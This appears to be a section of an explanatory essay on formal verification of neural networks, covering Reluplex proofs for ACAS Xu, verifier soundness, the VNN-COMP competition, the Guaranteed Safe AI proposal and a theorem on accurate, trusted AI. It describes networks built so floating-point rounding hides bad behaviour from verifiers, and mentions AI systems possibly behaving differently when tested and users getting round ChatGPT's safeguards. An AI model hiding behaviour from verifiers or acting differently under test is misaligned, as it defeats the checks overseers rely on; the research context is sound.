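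The theorems hold for any table of verdicts, even one in which every verdict is wrong. They guarantee only that the rules introduce no new errors, just as modus ponens introduces none when it is applied to the false premise that Ann is a member. In the extended version of their paper, Allen and colleagues accept that wrong verdicts lead to unsound conclusions, but say this is no worse than reasoning from any other database with false entries.

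On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, leading models gave a definite verdict of "true" or "false" in 58 per cent of cases. Their F1 score on those cases, averaged over the two verdicts, was 0.74, compared with 0.66 when they had to choose true or false every time. Part of the difference may come from skipping the harder questions.

The extended version also describes a working program, which Allen and colleagues tried on 228 statements about medicines. Some of the rules were deliberately false, such as "benzodiazepines are non-addictive". The program derived 712 more statements and queried GPT-4o about each one. One of them was that Valium, a benzodiazepine, is non-addictive. GPT-4o refuted it, so the program recorded a glut. The program found 92 gluts, including one for each of the 25 opioids that were non-addictive according to another false rule.

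None of the checks described earlier in this section would have tested those rules, because they assume the policy or medical rules are correct. But the planted errors concerned well-known drugs. If GPT-4o had no information about a drug, it could neither verify nor refute the claim, and the false conclusion would stand. If it had learned the same error, it would confirm the false conclusion, and the program would record agreement.

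## Proofs about trained networks: ACAS Xu and guaranteed safe AI

A solver that checks a chatbot's answers has to check each new answer separately. For some networks, researchers can instead prove in advance that every input in a stated region gives an output with a stated property. A proof like this, which covers every case allowed by its stated assumptions, is called a formal guarantee. The best-known example concerns 45 small networks that tell unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft.

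### The smallest example

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit adds up weighted values from the previous layer and usually applies a simple function to the sum. A very common choice is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

Suppose a network takes one number x between 0 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The output is always 0, but we only want a program to prove that it stays between −0.5 and 0.5. A method called interval bounds, which takes little compute, tracks the lowest and highest value each unit could have. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the method concludes only that the difference lies between −1 and 1, because it doesn't account for the two units always having the same value. If the program splits the input range in half and checks each half separately, each ReLU varies by at most 0.5 within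 a half, so the method proves that the output stays between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Inputs | Bounds on each ReLU | Bounds on the output | Within 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | not proved |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | proved |

Proving that the output stays within 0.01 of 0 would require cutting the input range into 100 pieces, and a network with five inputs, each cut into 100 pieces, would need ten billion. A method that keeps the formulas can show that the output in this case is exactly 0, because ReLU(x) = x throughout the region and the output is therefore x − x.

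A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs and answers "true", "false" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever it answers "true", and complete if it answers "true" whenever the property holds. Interval bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete. A program that searches for a counterexample and answers "true" if it finds none is complete, because a property that holds has no counterexamples, but it is unsound, because the search may miss a counterexample when one exists.

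### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a table of over two gigabytes, which raised concerns because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory. They then explored replacing the table with neural networks of less than three megabytes. An earlier way of certifying such systems was to simulate 1.5 million encounters. But the networks accept a continuous range of inputs, so no number of simulations can rule out bad advice for an input between the tested ones.

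In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to prove properties of an ACAS Xu prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

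A ReLU is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs 0. Once we know which ReLUs are active, the network is a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can determine whether any input in the region violates the property. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows their values not to match, and repairs the mismatches one by one. It splits the problem into the active and inactive cases only after repairing the same ReLU five times. After splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, it often didn't need to split on the rest.

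Z3 and another general-purpose solver solved none of eight simple test problems within the four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each, but it took longer to check the properties that mattered.

| Property | Networks proved | Networks with a violation | Out of time | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
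| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, slower and moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
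| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a second network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

The violation of property 8 was a real fault: Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 came from the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, which the experts later decided was acceptable. On that view, the specification was wrong rather than the networks. That may well be right, but a specification gives less assurance if people can drop it after seeing the results.

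The time a proof takes depends on the size of the input region as well as the size of the network. Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to an input could alter the network's advice. For one input, proving that no change of up to 0.01 would alter the advice took six seconds, while proving it for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours.

A region can also be too narrow to be of much use. Property 3 covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, with the unmanned aircraft flying at least 980 feet per second and the intruder at least 960. They approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of three degrees per second moves the aircraft about 22 feet sideways. The proof rules out a wrong "clear of conflict" at the last moment, but it doesn't cover an intruder two miles away, when a turn would still help. None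 of the ten properties states that an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues leave proving that for later work.

### Verifiers that were wrong

Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex's rules are sound and complete, but their program did not fully implement those rules. For speed, it used floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. The program measured its accumulated rounding error from time to time and restored its equations when the error grew too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these steps do not guarantee soundness.

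Later research showed that an attacker could exploit such errors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) considers a buyer who accepts a network from a stranger because a verifier has approved it. The seller could build the network so that rounding hides its bad behaviour. The paper demonstrates such an attack on a verifier called CROWN. It also exploits rounding against another verifier, MIPVerify, without altering the network. According to Szász and colleagues, another group exploited rounding inside the optimisation software that some verifiers use.

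Szász and colleagues found a problem that more precise verifiers would not solve. Rounding makes a sum depend on the number format and the order of the terms.

| Sum, from left to right | 32-bit numbers | 64-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ | 0 | 1 |
| 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 | 1 | 1 |

32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. Szász and colleagues hid sums like this in a network that recognises handwritten digits and used the results to switch its behaviour. One version classified 98.11 per cent of images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 per cent with 32-bit numbers. Another, running on a graphics processor, worked when it received images in batches of ten but failed when it received them one at a time, because the batch size changed the order in which the software added the numbers.

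They tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All missed the switch that depended on the number format and the hardest of the three that depended on order. None of the eight computing environments they tried triggered that last switch, although a different one could. The networks were also designed to fool verifiers, and such sums are unlikely to arise in ordinary training.

The verifiers may have taken only valid steps here. They proved something about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but nobody runs that network. The claim they checked therefore differed from the one the user meant, just as the formula given to a proof checker may differ from the rule on the library's door. Szász and colleagues suggest that verifiers will have to assume a particular machine with a fixed number format and order of operations, but they don't offer such a verifier.

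Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an annual competition deals with them. A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Usually nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so if two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. This exposes false alarms and many false proofs, but not errors that all the verifiers share.

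In earlier years the organisers also accepted inputs that violated a property only within a small numerical tolerance. One verifier could therefore prove a property while another found an input that violated a slightly relaxed version of it, and both verdicts could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, such an input no longer overturns another verifier's proof. One entrant, Agate, returned invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug. Second place went to vibecheck, which its developers produced with Claude Code in two months. Its score is good evidence that its verdicts agree with those of other tools, but does not prove that the program is sound.

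### How large a network?

The competition's problems show what researchers now attempt.

| Problem | Parameters in the network | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Generated road scenes | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

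A network's place on this list does not show that a verifier succeeded with it, and no single number describes the limit of what verifiers can handle. The questions about VGGNet16 range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all of them, and a huge network can be manageable if very little of its input varies. The vision transformers are more informative about language models, which are also transformers. The team that proposed them made them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. They classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and the question for each image is whether the classification stays the same under a change of 1/255 in every colour value. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in the LogicSkills test, has nearly a million times as many parameters.

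The other obstacle is stating the region and the property formally, which faster verifiers would not remove. A formula can describe every image that differs from a given one by at most 1/255 in any value, but no comparable formula covers every way of asking whether Ann may borrow a book, or every answer that would mislead her.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to seek guarantees of this kind for powerful AI systems that act in the world. The paper has 17 authors, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex. A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, depends on three components:

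- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

The verifier may produce a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that bound that improves with more computation.

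Dalrymple and colleagues think that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Even accurate test results may stop holding when conditions change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but that may no longer be true once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4 per cent.

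To see what such a guarantee would rest on, suppose that somebody wanted one for ACAS Xu. The world model might state that the intruder keeps its speed and heading and that the unmanned aircraft starts to turn within a second of the advice. The specification might be that the two never come within 500 feet of each other. The argument for safety would then have three premises:

1. In the world model, the system always meets the specification.
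2. The real world behaves as the model describes.
3. Whatever meets the specification is safe.

The verifier proves only the first premise. If the intruder's pilot sees the other aircraft and turns, the second premise is false and the proof does not apply, even if a machine has checked it.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this. They require the world model to include every effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more than will really happen. For example, the model could let the intruder turn in any direction at any moment, and a proof would then cover the pilot's reaction. But the more possibilities a model allows, the more often a safe system will fail to get a proof, which is the same drawback that interval bounds had in the smallest example. People can also add only the possibilities they have thought of. Like ONCOCIN's checker, which used only the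 attributes in its rules, a verifier can't detect a physical effect that the world model omits. Using several world models, which the proposal allows, helps only if they don't all omit the same thing. Engineers know most of the forces that matter for a bridge, but nobody has a comparable model of how a highly capable AI system affects people and institutions.

The third premise may be harder still. A specification such as "never cause harm to a human" needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that these are difficult, but point out that theoretical proposals for both exist and that one can sometimes define harm for a particular setting, for example as two aircraft coming closer than a minimum distance. Where no single specification is adequate, they suggest using several, or learning a range of them from data. But a learned specification may itself be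 wrong, and a guarantee based on it would then have the same weakness of learned systems that it was supposed to remove.

This objection is stronger because the paper itself argues, in its case for worrying about AI, that formal statements of a goal tend to leave a substantial gap between what people wrote and what they intended. One can reply that a safety specification is easier to write than a goal, because it only has to exclude what people can't accept rather than capture everything they want, and it can exclude more than necessary. This reply is convincing for aircraft, which can keep further apart, but less so for a system that gives medical or political advice, where refusing to act can also do harm.

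Probability bounds also depend on assumptions. If each of two detectors misses an obstacle one time in a thousand, and the misses are independent, both will miss it one time in a million. Heavy fog that blinds both detectors would break the assumption of independence. An attacker can break it too, as happened when the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture combined separate faults in two proof checkers.

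By autumn 2026, progress was clearest on the verifier. Metz, writing in The New York Times, describes companies that use AI and Lean to prove that software is free of certain faults. One of them is &Truth, which Barrett co-founded. Experts take years to do this work by hand, and the companies hope to do it in hours or days. Software is a favourable case because much of the "world" that a program affects is the computer it runs on. Even so, somebody must first write the specification, and Metz adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program. A program verified this way is also not a guaranteed safe AI system as the 2024 proposal defines it, because that requires a model of the world outside the computer.

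### Never wrong, but allowed to abstain

A verifier that returns "unknown" makes no false claim. But Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) prove that, under strict definitions of "accurate", "trusted" and "human-level", no AI system can answer everything people can answer and abstain only on the rest. They presented the theorem, from *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, at FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing.

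- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may reply "don't know" as often as it likes.
- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, it has at least some chance of solving the problem too.

According to the theorem, no system that is both accurate and trusted has human-level reasoning. The proof adapts the self-reference in Gödel's incompleteness theorem and in Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine whether any given program will eventually stop.

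In the simplest version, a system A has to judge whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they always stop. A always returns an answer, and it returns the same answer whenever it gets the same question. Somebody writes a program G that queries A about G itself. G runs forever if A returns "well-behaved" and stops at once otherwise.

| A's reply about G | What G then does | Was A right? |
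|---|---|---|
| "well-behaved" | runs forever | no |
| "not well-behaved" | stops | no |
| "don't know" | stops | A made no claim |

An accurate system therefore has to reply "don't know", and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can work through this table and conclude that G is well-behaved, which solves a problem that A can't. A could go through the same reasoning, but outputting the conclusion would make it false.

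The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes never finish. In that proof, G receives a complete record of A's work on some program instead of running A itself. G checks each step and contradicts A's verdict if it is "well-behaved". Retraining A to give the right answer about G doesn't help, because someone can write a new G around the retrained system.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove several variants. In one, a program runs A to check whether the program will still be running after T steps, stops if A outputs "yes", and otherwise runs forever. If A is accurate, the program can't stop within T steps, because it stops only after a "yes", which would then be false. A quick "yes" would make the program stop early, so A must either run for nearly T steps or abstain. A person who trusts A, however, knows the answer from a short proof, however large T is. In another variant,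 A's estimate of the probability that a program stops may be off by up to 0.25. If A always finishes, there is still a program that stops at least 99 per cent of the time and on which A always abstains.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem doesn't show that people reason better than machines. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose drew roughly that conclusion from Gödel's work, but Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not making that argument. The human proof about G assumes that A is accurate. If A is unreliable and replies "well-behaved", G runs forever, and the people who trusted A have a valid argument with a false conclusion. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could also give the right answer about G, as easily as a person could.

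The definition of human-level reasoning is also extremely demanding, since a system fails it by leaving a single problem unsolved. G is constructed only to contradict the system it refers to. Panigrahy and Sharan think such self-referential questions may become less far-fetched as AI systems grow more general, but they acknowledge that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The theorem doesn't estimate how often such a system would have to abstain on ordinary problems. A system may also abstain for reasons unrelated to self-reference, as Amazon's service does when its translations disagree.

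This limit may not apply to narrower questions. Reluplex's rules are complete for ReLU networks, so with enough time and exact arithmetic they would prove or disprove every property in the table, including the one that timed out. The theorem applies when the questions can be about any program, including programs that call the system.

Checking AI systems for safety could involve questions that broad. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to a verifier that checks whether programs ever enter a "harmful" state, as long as the verifier always finishes and never enters such a state itself. If it is accurate and trusted, there is a program that people can prove harmless but the verifier can't. A developer could accept this limit and refuse to run any program without a proof, but would then reject some harmless programs.
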